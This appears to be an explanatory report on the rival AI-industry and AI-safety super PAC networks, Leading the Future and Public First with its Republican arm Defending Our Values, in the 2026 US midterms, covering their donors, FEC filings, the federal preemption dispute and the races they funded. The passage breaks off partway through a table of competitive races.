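# Defending Our Values PAC and Leading the Future in the 2026 US midterm elections

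## The two groups and what they disagree about

Leading the Future and Public First, two networks of political committees, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections because they disagree about how far the government should regulate artificial intelligence. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national standard. It gets most of its money from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Defending Our Values PAC is the part of Public First that supports Republicans.

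### Super PACs and nonprofits

Both networks operate under campaign finance rules that took shape after the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010. Corporations and very wealthy people have since become a major and growing source of election money, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center wants Congress and the courts to undo those rules.

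The groups operate mainly through super PACs (political action committees). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate with a campaign, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

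The two groups mostly report independent expenditures, which are payments a committee makes to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. In a report of June 9, 2026 to the FEC (2026), for example, Defending Our Values listed $41,548 to SI Strategies, a firm in Lexington, Kentucky. The form has spaces for the candidate, the office, the purpose of the payment, and whether the money supports or opposes the candidate. It does not require the committee to explain why it chose that candidate.

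A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy group that can do some political work and generally does not have to name its donors. Critics call money that passes through such groups "dark money." These nonprofits can also run "issue ads," which mention a candidate and comment on his or her record. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat," the group's main duty is to file an annual return with the tax authorities stating the total it raised.

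Each network also runs one super PAC for Republicans and another for Democrats. One reason is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law will almost certainly need support from both parties, as NPR reported in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The other reason is probably the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran an ad calling a candidate a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior," The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Republican voters might trust that ad less if the same committee's name also appeared on ads for Democrats.

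### Leading the Future

In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill the House had passed. The vote was a loss for the AI industry, as Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea of a moratorium.

Leading the Future launched less than two months later, on August 25, with what its founders described as more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed." That was a statement about pledges; the sums that arrived are a matter for the FEC filings. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reproduces the press release, which lists these supporters:

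- Andreessen Horowitz
- Greg and Anna Brockman
- Ron Conway, an investor who runs the firm SV Angel
- Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir
- Perplexity, an AI search company

OpenAI is not on the list. Urwin wrote in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* that the company had given Leading the Future millions, but this appears to be a mistake. OpenAI does not donate to political committees, according to Deseret News (2026), and the Brockmans gave as individuals.

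Two political strategists run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with many Republican clients, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. From the start, they planned to use federal and state super PACs to pay for independent expenditures, and 501(c)(4) groups to develop policy and publish scorecards on legislators. Their first four target states were New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

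Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and Leading the Future copies Fairshake's method. danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* describes how that method works. The super PAC buys ads supporting politicians who side with the industry and opposing those who don't. The ads don't mention the industry and instead discuss whatever voters care about most, such as healthcare or inflation. The super PAC doesn't have to persuade the public that crypto or AI needs lighter rules, as long as politicians expect help if they agree with the industry and heavy spending against them if they don't.

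Fairshake's reputation rests on the 2024 elections. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and played a role in the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto skeptic (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Neither result proves that the money was decisive, but the method works as long as other politicians suspect that it was. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR that whichever side wins will use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates."

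There is a reasonable argument that the method will transfer badly from crypto to AI, because few voters had firm opinions about crypto and many have them about AI. Brad Carson, one of the founders of Public First, told NOTUS that he expected Leading the Future to have a much harder time because AI is a technology "that everyone has a view on." danieleth argued that heavy spending by two rival networks would itself draw attention to AI, and that voters who pay attention mostly want more regulation. Carson has an obvious interest in making this argument, and danieleth, who supported his side, wrote before either network had much of a record.

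### Public First

Former House members Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, announced Public First in November 2025. They planned a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party, and set a goal of $50 million, about half of what Leading the Future had announced. They later raised the goal to $75 million. In their press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, they promised to back candidates who would defend the public against "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation." They described their opponents in general terms, as "anti-safeguard super PACs."

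Defending Our Values registered with the FEC on November 25, 2025, according to White's spending tracker, Citation Needed. Stewart leads the PAC, and Carson leads its Democratic counterpart, Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Stewart left Congress in 2023. He told Deseret News that his interest in AI came from his years on the House Intelligence Committee, particularly its part in approving Project Maven, a program that brought AI into military intelligence. He said he wants the United States to beat China in AI, also one of Leading the Future's main themes. He wants rules on "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released." He also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. This role is slightly awkward because Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Stewart said he was "disappointed" by that effort but encouraged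 by the administration's later requests for early access to new models for testing.

Early reports describe two Public First super PACs and later ones describe three, since the network also has a bipartisan committee. Laid side by side, the two networks look like this:

| Role | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
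| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Data center committee | Building the Future | none |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Chris Stewart and Brad Carson |

Defending Our Values is therefore comparable to American Mission, and Leading the Future is comparable to the whole Public First network. Comparing Defending Our Values alone with all of Leading the Future leaves out Public First's spending on Democrats and overstates the gap between the two sides.

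The two groups also differ in where their money enters, which the table doesn't show. Most of Leading the Future's money comes in through its lead super PAC, which then passes it on. In the second quarter of 2026, the lead committee sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First's money instead comes in through its nonprofit, Public First Action, which supplied nearly all of the money that Defending Our Values raised, according to figures in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

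Leading the Future PAC lists its donors by name in its reports, but donors to Public First Action may never be named publicly. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First Action's only disclosed donor as of April 2026 was Anthropic, an AI company and rival of OpenAI. Leading the Future can also raise money through Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors either.

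### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Several states have passed AI laws, but Congress has not passed a general one, so whether the existing rules stay in force depends on preemption.

When Leading the Future launched, its founders, Moffatt and Vlasto, complained of a "vast force" that wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation." In November 2025, Build American AI began a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws. Its director, Nathan Leamer, called for "a uniform national approach to AI," according to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). Vlasto later told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the network's candidates would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework."

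Public First Action opposes preemption of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards," according to the list of the nonprofit's priorities that Anthropic (2026) published when it announced its first gift to the group. The same item includes support for a "robust" federal framework.

Both sides say they want a national law. While defending Anthropic's support for a California law, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a uniform federal approach is "preferable to a patchwork of state laws." Public First Action's first ad in Tennessee praised a bill that would write Trump's call for a national framework into law, as Axios reported in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Three Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needs regulation. A candidate's statements about "national standards" or "safeguards" are often a poor guide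 to which network will support them.

The two groups disagree about what a federal law must contain before it overrides state laws. Leading the Future argues that the variety of state laws is already harmful, because a company that offers one model across the country has to satisfy every state at once. Moffatt and Vlasto connect that burden to jobs and to competition with China. Public First's supporters answer that Congress may take years to act, and that removing state laws in the meantime would leave no rules at all. Their best example is the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state action for a decade. Amodei objected that it would have done so "without offering a federal alternative."

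Each group's position depends on a vague term. NOTUS described "national regulatory framework" as an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. That description is harsh, but Andreessen Horowitz did support the moratorium, which included no framework. Public First, for its part, can always judge a federal bill too weak to justify preemption. Anthropic, writing about its second gift, argued for civil penalties and for a government power to block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic does not speak for Public First, but if the network insists on anything similar, few of the bills now expected would qualify.

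The question of federal preemption stayed open through the primaries. Two attempts at preemption failed in Congress in 2025, and that December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order depended heavily on federal agencies, and Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that several had missed their deadlines by June 2026. The Commerce Department was late with a review of state laws, which held up the Federal Communications Commission, and the Federal Trade Commission had not issued its promised policy statement. The Justice Department had moved faster and joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were also promoting a preemption bill. The advocacy group Demand Progress organized 130 groups to oppose the bill in a letter that Radio Free (2026) publicized.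 In July, NPR reported that federal legislation was still stalled.

The two networks do not always oppose each other on issues other than preemption. Public First Action also wants export controls on AI chips and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Leading the Future has a committee for data centers, the large computing sites that have become unpopular with people who live nearby, while Defending Our Values is neutral on them.

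Some observers doubt that either side's stated principles explain the fight. White told NPR that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." She notes in Citation Needed's *Networks* that critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would benefit its own business. Campaign Legal Center treats the money on both sides as one industry's attempt to influence its own regulation. Anthropic replies that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, a group that includes Anthropic.

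## What the financial filings show

By the autumn of 2026 the Leading the Future network had raised about $76 million, roughly nine times the $8.4 million raised by Defending Our Values, which is only one arm of another network. The Republican arm of Leading the Future spent about twice as much on candidates as Defending Our Values did. The two networks as a whole may have spent similar amounts on candidates.

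Committees report independent expenditures within a day or so of making them, but they report donors and cash only at set intervals. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its software collects both kinds of report from the FEC every six hours. Spending figures therefore run to early December 2026, while most figures for donors and cash stop in September or October.

Post-election reports began to appear on December 3. Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026) relayed the largest result, that President Trump's super PAC had spent $471 million and had almost nothing left. That was several times what the two AI networks spent combined. The latest balances Transformer had on December 1 were from September 30 for Defending Our Values and October 14 for Think Big, so any figure for what the AI committees had left after the election is an estimate.

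### Defending Our Values and American Mission

Defending Our Values had raised $8.41 million by September 30, 2026, and had spent $7.88 million on independent expenditures by December 1, according to Transformer. The PAC spent very little on overhead.

Public First Action gave $7.94 million, which the tracker splits between two versions of the nonprofit's name, and the Public First super PAC gave $300,000. Together they supplied about $8.24 million, or 98% of the total. Five people gave the rest:

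- Jan Leike, of Anthropic: $100,000
- Todor Markov, of Meta Superintelligence Labs: $50,000
- Peter Lofgren, of Anthropic: $5,000
- Donovan Liam, self-employed: $5,000
- Matthew Fisher, of Adobe: $1,000

Defending Our Values PAC kept little in reserve. It started 2026 with $23,571, raised $5.33 million by June 3 and had $483,851 left that day, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Public First Action seems to have sent money as the PAC needed it. If so, the PAC's low balance is a poor guide to how much more it could have spent.

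American Mission, the counterpart to Defending Our Values, had received $20 million from Leading the Future PAC by June 30, 2026. American Mission's independent expenditures had reached $16.3 million by early December, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. That is about twice the figure for Defending Our Values.

The ratio rises to 2.4 if Building the Future is included. This data center committee began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.51 million, all supporting one Republican. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows no receipts for the committee through September 30, so the filings up to that date do not identify who paid for the ads. According to Citation Needed, the committee draws on the same core backers as the rest of the network.

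### Who paid for Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future PAC $25 million on August 22, 2025. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, and Perplexity gave $100,000. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists no other donors; the only other income was $210,579 in bank interest.

The form lists the $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz twice, once under the firm's name and again as $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, because the firm is a partnership. Adding up all the entries therefore overstates contributions. The committee's own total of $50.1 million counts the gift once.

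Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on February 11, 2026. It was the only contribution in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March. The report divides the money between the two founders in the same way, bringing each founder's total to $25 million.

The Brockmans did not give their second $25 million. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million in total, and it told The New York Times in February that the second half would come in the first quarter of 2026. According to the Times's later reporting, summarized in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), no gift came in the first or second quarter. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and apologized for the distraction that the super PAC had become. Some employees had criticized his gift as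 an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, attributed the decision partly to an internal revolt at OpenAI. That is plausible, although Brockman had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

Two smaller gifts went directly to Leading the Future's affiliates. Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000 in October 2025, and Citation Needed lists $250,000 from a technology company, apparently to American Mission. The outside money in federal filings therefore totals about $75.9 million, all but $850,000 of it from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.

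In a May complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026) gave a higher figure for the network's funding, over $125 million. If that figure includes pledges, the $25 million that the Brockmans pledged but the filings do not show would explain about half of the difference. Gifts to the nonprofit or to state committees might explain the rest. The launch announcement listed Joe Lonsdale as a supporter, but he does not appear as a donor in either of the lead committee's first two reports.

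### Transfers and double counting

Leading the Future PAC does not buy candidate ads itself. As of June 4, 2026, it had made no independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. The committee sent $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big on December 15, 2025, and again on February 24, 2026, before its $10 million transfers in the second quarter. It also gave $500,000 to Build American AI in October 2025 and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for non-federal elections, in March 2026.

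These transfers make it easy to count the same money twice. By October 14, 2026, Think Big had raised $25.03 million, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future PAC, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Leading the Future PAC had already reported that $24.5 million as receipts when its own donors gave it. The two committees' receipts add up to about $100.6 million, but only about $76.1 million came from outside the network or from interest. Adding American Mission's receipts would count at least another $20 million twice.

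Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million for the network still looks about $5 million too high, even though it excludes most of the transfers. It credits Think Big with $5.5 million, but the only outside gift in Transformer's record is Conway's $500,000. The other $5 million equals the amount of one of the lead committee's transfers.

Comparing the two lead committees is also misleading, because Public First's money enters mainly through its nonprofit. Leading the Future PAC had taken in $75.54 million, including interest, by March 31, 2026. The Public First super PAC passed only $300,000 to Defending Our Values, although its network has some large individual donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million.

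### Cash on hand

Leading the Future PAC held a large reserve all year, while Defending Our Values had little money in the bank on each of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Leading the Future | Defending Our Values |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | $39.3 million (lead committee) | $23,571 |
| March 31 | $51.1 million (lead committee) | – |
| June 3 | – | $483,851 |
| June 30 | more than $31 million (lead committee) | – |
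| September 30 | – | $632,871 |
| October | $34 million (whole network) | – |

The lead committee's balance fell by about $20 million in the second quarter, the amount it sent to its two main arms, so it must have received very little new money.

The October figure comes from *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis by the news site Bot Mutiny. The figure covers the network's arms as well as its lead committee, including $1.94 million that Think Big held on October 14, so the network's reserve did not necessarily grow between July and October.

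By a rough sum, the network had at most about $30 million left after the election, unless new donors appeared late in the campaign. It took in about $76 million, including early interest. It spent $37.6 million on federal candidates and sent $3.5 million to Build American AI and the Florida committee. Other costs came to at least $5 million, mostly at Think Big. Think Big's total spending by mid-October was already $4.3 million higher than its candidate spending as of December. Citation Needed lists "$0" in remaining cash, but this is probably a missing value.

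Holding so much back could reflect caution or a plan to spend the money later. Curi reported that groups favoring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. The unspent money is still of some use to a network that copies Fairshake, because politicians can see it.

### How close the two networks were

Leading the Future's arms made $37.6 million in independent expenditures, according to Citation Needed's count in early December. This is about half of what the network raised. Think Big accounted for about $18.8 million, American Mission for $16.3 million and Building the Future for $2.5 million.

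Sledge found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, so at most $30.2 million of its $37.6 million can have gone to primaries. That means Public First spent at least $20.5 million in the primaries, assuming that Sledge and Citation Needed counted the same kinds of spending.

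The upper limit comes from a published total of $79 million for all AI super PACs. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves $41.4 million for all other groups, including those outside both networks. Public First's independent expenditures were therefore probably between $20.5 million and $41.4 million. At the lower end, Leading the Future outspent it by almost two to one, and at the upper end Public First spent slightly more. The filings are consistent with the two networks spending similar amounts on candidates, but these totals are too imprecise to establish that they did.

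Public First has claimed a total of more than $63 million, of which at least $21.6 million must be something other than super PAC spending, such as issue ads, state races or the nonprofit's running costs. The $110 million total in Bloomberg's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) may include Public First's claim and Leading the Future's $37.6 million, which add up to about $101 million, with smaller groups making up the rest. If so, it combines a broad measure for Public First with a narrow one for Leading the Future, and can't be used to determine which network spent more on candidates.

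Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. This includes donations from individual researchers and groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support and whose super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million. The $48 million is already more than Leading the Future's candidate spending for the whole election. This does not prove that the safety side spent more than the industry overall, because Leading the Future was not the only source of industry money.

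Campaign Legal Center reported in September that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The total includes gifts from both Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors, and the recipients had not spent many of the gifts it counts.

### What the filings leave out

The largest gap in the filings concerns the nonprofits. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend Anthropic's money on elections.

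The effect of this condition is unclear. If it covered both gifts, the $7.94 million that Public First Action sent to Defending Our Values came from other donors, whom the PAC's reports do not identify. Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly, by paying for policy work that the nonprofit would otherwise have funded from those donors' gifts. The July gift, at least, cannot have paid for the first $5.33 million that Defending Our Values raised in 2026, because that money had arrived by early June.

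Public First Action also has a $15 million project aimed at conservatives, nearly twice what Defending Our Values had raised by the end of September. If the project is limited to issue ads and organizing, its spending would not appear in the PAC's reports or in the independent expenditure totals. Comparing the two Republican arms could therefore understate how much Public First spent to reach Republicans.

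Leading the Future's filings have a similar gap. The lead committee's reports through March 2026 show only $500,000 going to Build American AI, a nonprofit whose campaign for a national policy cost $10 million. Unless later transfers made up the difference, most of the campaign's money came from donors who do not appear in those reports.

The filings can also be unclear about who ultimately received the money. On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, paid for goods and services through shell companies set up to hide their real spending (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, an amount equal to about four fifths of the network's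 candidate spending.

American Mission's *FEC Schedule E* (2026), from June 10, for example, lists two payments totaling $220,617 to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC of Reno, Nevada, in connection with Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. The stated purposes are media placement, media production and text messages, but the form does not identify the stations that ran the ads or the firms that made them.

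A single payee's name is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since campaigns commonly hire a media firm that then pays others. Defending Our Values also reports payments to consulting firms. The Center makes the more serious allegation that certain companies exist to conceal the real recipients. Even if this is correct, the reported amounts, dates and candidates could still be accurate, and the spending totals would not change. However, the reports would not show who did the work or whether anyone connected with the network profited from it.

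The complaint remains an allegation. Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, asked it for comment.

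## Where the two networks spent, and who won

Defending Our Values spent on ten Republicans in eight races, and the records show Leading the Future on the opposite side in only one of them, Florida's 25th District. Both networks backed the same candidate in the Oklahoma Senate race. The networks' one large battle was a Democratic primary in New York, in which Defending Our Values took no part.

### The ten candidates

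The Defending Our Values figures below come from Transformer and cover spending through December 1, 2026. They add up to the PAC's $7.88 million in independent expenditures, so no candidate is missing. A dash means the sources cited in this section do not settle the point.

| Candidate | Race | Defending Our Values | Leading the Future's arms | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
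| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th District | $1.49 million for | none by March 31 | – | – |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah, 3rd District | $998,739 for | – | – | – |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd District | $959,908 for | none reported | Won | Lost to Shomari Figures |
| Alexandra Mealer | Texas, 9th District | $904,612 for | none by March 31 | Runoff, outcome – | – |
| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th District | $857,426 for | Think Big: $309,574 for Jared Moskowitz | Won | Lost to Moskowitz |
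| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma, Senate | $808,341 for | American Mission: $473,518 for Hern | Apparently won | – |
| John Cowan | – | $758,576 for | – | – | – |
| Daniel Franzese | Florida, 25th District | $740,265 against | as for Singer | Lost to Singer | Not on the ballot |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $262,625 for | none reported | Won | Won |
| Briscoe Cain | Texas, 9th District | $98,042 against | none by March 31 | – | – |

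Only three of the eight races have a confirmed general election result here, and the PAC's candidate won one of them.

Almost a third of the money went to two Texas districts. Transformer's *All Activity*, which dates each payment through March 31, shows about $480,000 for De La Cruz and $224,000 for Mealer, all in the second half of February, shortly before the primary. The PAC then spent about $1 million more on De La Cruz and about $680,000 more on Mealer. Both probably survived the first round, because a committee has little reason to keep spending on a candidate who is out of the race. Guardrails Alliance's spending tracker listed Mealer's race as a runoff, which is some direct evidence in her case. It showed about $40,000 against Cain at that stage. The PAC later more than doubled that sum, which suggests he was her opponent in the runoff.

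In Alabama, the PAC began in July with $148,575 of television ads and $80,000 of digital ads for Marques, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Marques won his primary and then lost to Figures, the Democratic incumbent, in a district the state had redrawn to favor Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes the PAC's $960,000 as primary spending and counts more than $200,000 that crypto groups spent supporting Marques and opposing Figures.

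### Florida's 25th District

Florida adopted a new congressional map in 2026. Two election analysts quoted in Ballotpedia's *Moskowitz, Singer compete in Florida's redrawn 25th Congressional District* (2026) said the new 25th District had "no true predecessor." Moskowitz, a Democrat first elected in the 23rd District in 2022, ran in the 25th against Singer. Defending Our Values had spent $857,426 for Singer, and Think Big had spent $309,574 for Moskowitz. The filing dates make the race look less like a head-to-head contest between the two groups than these totals do.

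Each FEC report includes a running total of the committee's spending on that election, for and against all candidates. The total was $23,873 after a mailing for Singer on July 22, and $1,538,752 in a report signed on August 5. By December, the PAC had spent $1,597,691 supporting Singer and opposing Franzese, so it spent at most $58,939 after August 5. Even if all of that went to supporting Singer, at least 93% of the PAC's spending for him came before the August 18 primary.

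The Republican National Committee (2026) declared the party united behind Singer on the day of the primary. Defending Our Values then did very little to help him against Moskowitz. On October 22, Citation Needed's *Public First* already showed the same rounded total for the PAC's spending on Singer as Transformer did in December, so the PAC seems to have spent nothing on the race in its last two weeks.

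Think Big does not appear in Transformer's *FL House District 25*, a snapshot from August 4, so its money for Moskowitz must have arrived later, when Defending Our Values had almost finished spending. Defending Our Values helped choose the Republican nominee, and Think Big helped Moskowitz, the Democrat who beat him by 51.5% to 46.4%.

Published figures for Think Big's spending differ. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, gives $259,574 from an analysis of FEC data and notes that CNBC had reported $310,000. Transformer gives $309,574, which CNBC evidently rounded. Sataua's figure is exactly $50,000 lower than Transformer's, so it probably omits one payment. A late payment would not explain the gap, because CNBC published the higher figure a week before the election.

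### How often the two networks met

In Oklahoma the two networks together spent $1.28 million supporting Hern and nothing against him, according to Transformer's *OK Senate*. American Mission's share was the $220,617 it reported in June and another $252,901 on July 2. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* lists the July payment as general election spending, so the table has Hern as the apparent winner of his primary. If he won in November, both networks can count him as a success, although they disagree about the main question he would vote on.

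American Mission's other Republican primaries were mostly in different districts from those where Defending Our Values was active:

- **Chris Gober, Texas's 10th District.** American Mission spent $747,550, and Gober won the primary, according to Transformer's *TX House District 10 Primary*. He had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC and was running for the seat of Michael McCaul, who was retiring. About half of the money paid to air a single ad, by The Texas Tribune's account.
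- **Jessica Steinmann, Texas's 8th District.** She won her primary after $511,025 of support.
- **Tom Sell, Texas's 19th District.** American Mission spent $578,986 on him in the second week of March. Transformer's spring summary lists the race as going to a runoff, and came too early to include the outcome.
- **Aaron Flint, Montana's 1st District.** He won the primary with $428,924 of support, according to Transformer's *MT House District 01 Primary*.

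Defending Our Values did not spend in any of these four districts. All of its independent expenditures were on ten candidates who ran elsewhere.

The early record for Texas as a whole is similar. The Texas Tribune reported on April 1 that at least seven Texas candidates for Congress had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs. Transformer's dated list also shows seven candidates, with support totaling $2.82 million. American Mission backed Gober, Steinmann, Sell and Jace Yarbrough, while the Public First network backed De La Cruz, Mealer and the Democrat Colin Allred. Each candidate was running in a different district.

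By June, the two networks had mostly chosen not to compete in the same races, ArcaMax reported, with the primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, as the one big exception. They later opposed each other in Florida's 25th District, the only other confirmed head-to-head race, but both sides spent heavily at the same time only in New York.

The count of two could be slightly low. Think Big cannot have fought Defending Our Values anywhere else, since its 17 candidates account for its full $18.79 million and only Moskowitz was in one of the races Defending Our Values spent on. American Mission had a longer list of candidates and might have supported a rival to Maloy or Cowan, but it cannot have attacked either of them directly, because Citation Needed shows that Leading the Future's arms spent nothing against any Republican.

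The networks may have avoided each other for practical reasons. A committee that wants grateful members of Congress gets more for its money in races where no one is funding the opponent. Both networks were also looking for Republicans who could win a primary, and there may have been enough open seats for them to choose different races.

### New York's 12th District

The exception was the June Democratic primary for the House seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. With more than $40 million of outside money, it was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Think Big spent $8.16 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and former Palantir data scientist who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety practices of large AI developers. That was more than two fifths of everything Think Big spent on candidates. The Public First network supported Bores through Jobs and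 Democracy. Sataua puts that support at about $15 million and Citation Needed puts it at $13.2 million. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks fits the lower figure better. Defending Our Values spent nothing on the race.

Leading the Future succeeded in defeating Bores, the sponsor of a law it disliked, who finished second to Micah Lasher. But it did not gain an obvious ally, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The result may still serve as a warning to other legislators. It is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation or that the ads decided the race, since Bores had the support of the larger of the two networks in this contest and faced several well-known rivals.

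### The general election

Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Both networks had backed Republicans in close races, and most of those Republicans lost.

Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham by 51.1% to 46.7%. American Mission and Building the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to Sataua, more than the network spent on any other candidate except Bores. Other totals range from nearly $4.1 million (White, the day after the election) to $5.2 million (Citation Needed, in December). The highest total may include spending on both Grahams. Citation Needed reported in the summer that American Mission had spent $374,286 on Lindsey Graham in the same Senate race, and adding that to Sataua's figure gives about $5.2 million.

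Flint lost the general election in Montana, conceding to Democrat Sam Forstag, who led 51.5% to 45.7%. American Mission had spent about $160,000 more on the race after the primary, for a total of $590,428. When the committee first backed Flint, Fox News described his district as reliably Republican and suggested that outside money could be decisive in the primary.

Laurie Buckhout's loss in North Carolina's 1st District is a less direct defeat for the network. American Mission spent $509,067 supporting her in February, and she won the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which belongs to neither network, spent $612,000 against her in the general election. She conceded to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, who led 50.1% to 46.8%.

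Singer and Marques, whom Defending Our Values backed, also lost. The PAC's one confirmed winner was Ricketts, who beat the independent Dan Osborn by 50.3% to 43.7%. The wider Public First network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th District, and Democrat Manny Rutinel won the seat. That money came from another of the network's committees, since Evans is not on Defending Our Values' list.

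The national result makes it hard to credit or blame AI money for much of this. Candidates from the same party lost on the same night, even though the networks backing them had opposite views on AI.

### What the scorecards count

Sledge's analysis for The Intercept matched FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That figure dates from late October and doesn't measure how well the spending worked. The percentage might be somewhat higher today, since the $4.8 million for Graham alone equals about 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle, although part of it paid for her primary runoff. The basic finding would still hold. Stan, citing WIRED, puts Leading the Future's general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

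The two networks spent a small share of their money in contested general elections, but most of the $50.7 million they spent in primaries went to races where the outcome was in doubt, by Sledge's count. Bores accounted for 42% of the primary spending. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress.

In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if independent raters call it a toss-up or say it leans to one party. If they rate it likely or solid for one party, she treats money for the favorite as backing a probable winner and money for the other side as backing an underdog. The day after the election, the crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

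Those totals are mostly about crypto. More than $64 million went to a single Senate race in Ohio, in which neither AI network features in White's account. By that account, the two AI networks had money in only five of the twelve:

| Race | Network and candidate | Outcome for the network |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Graham | Lost |
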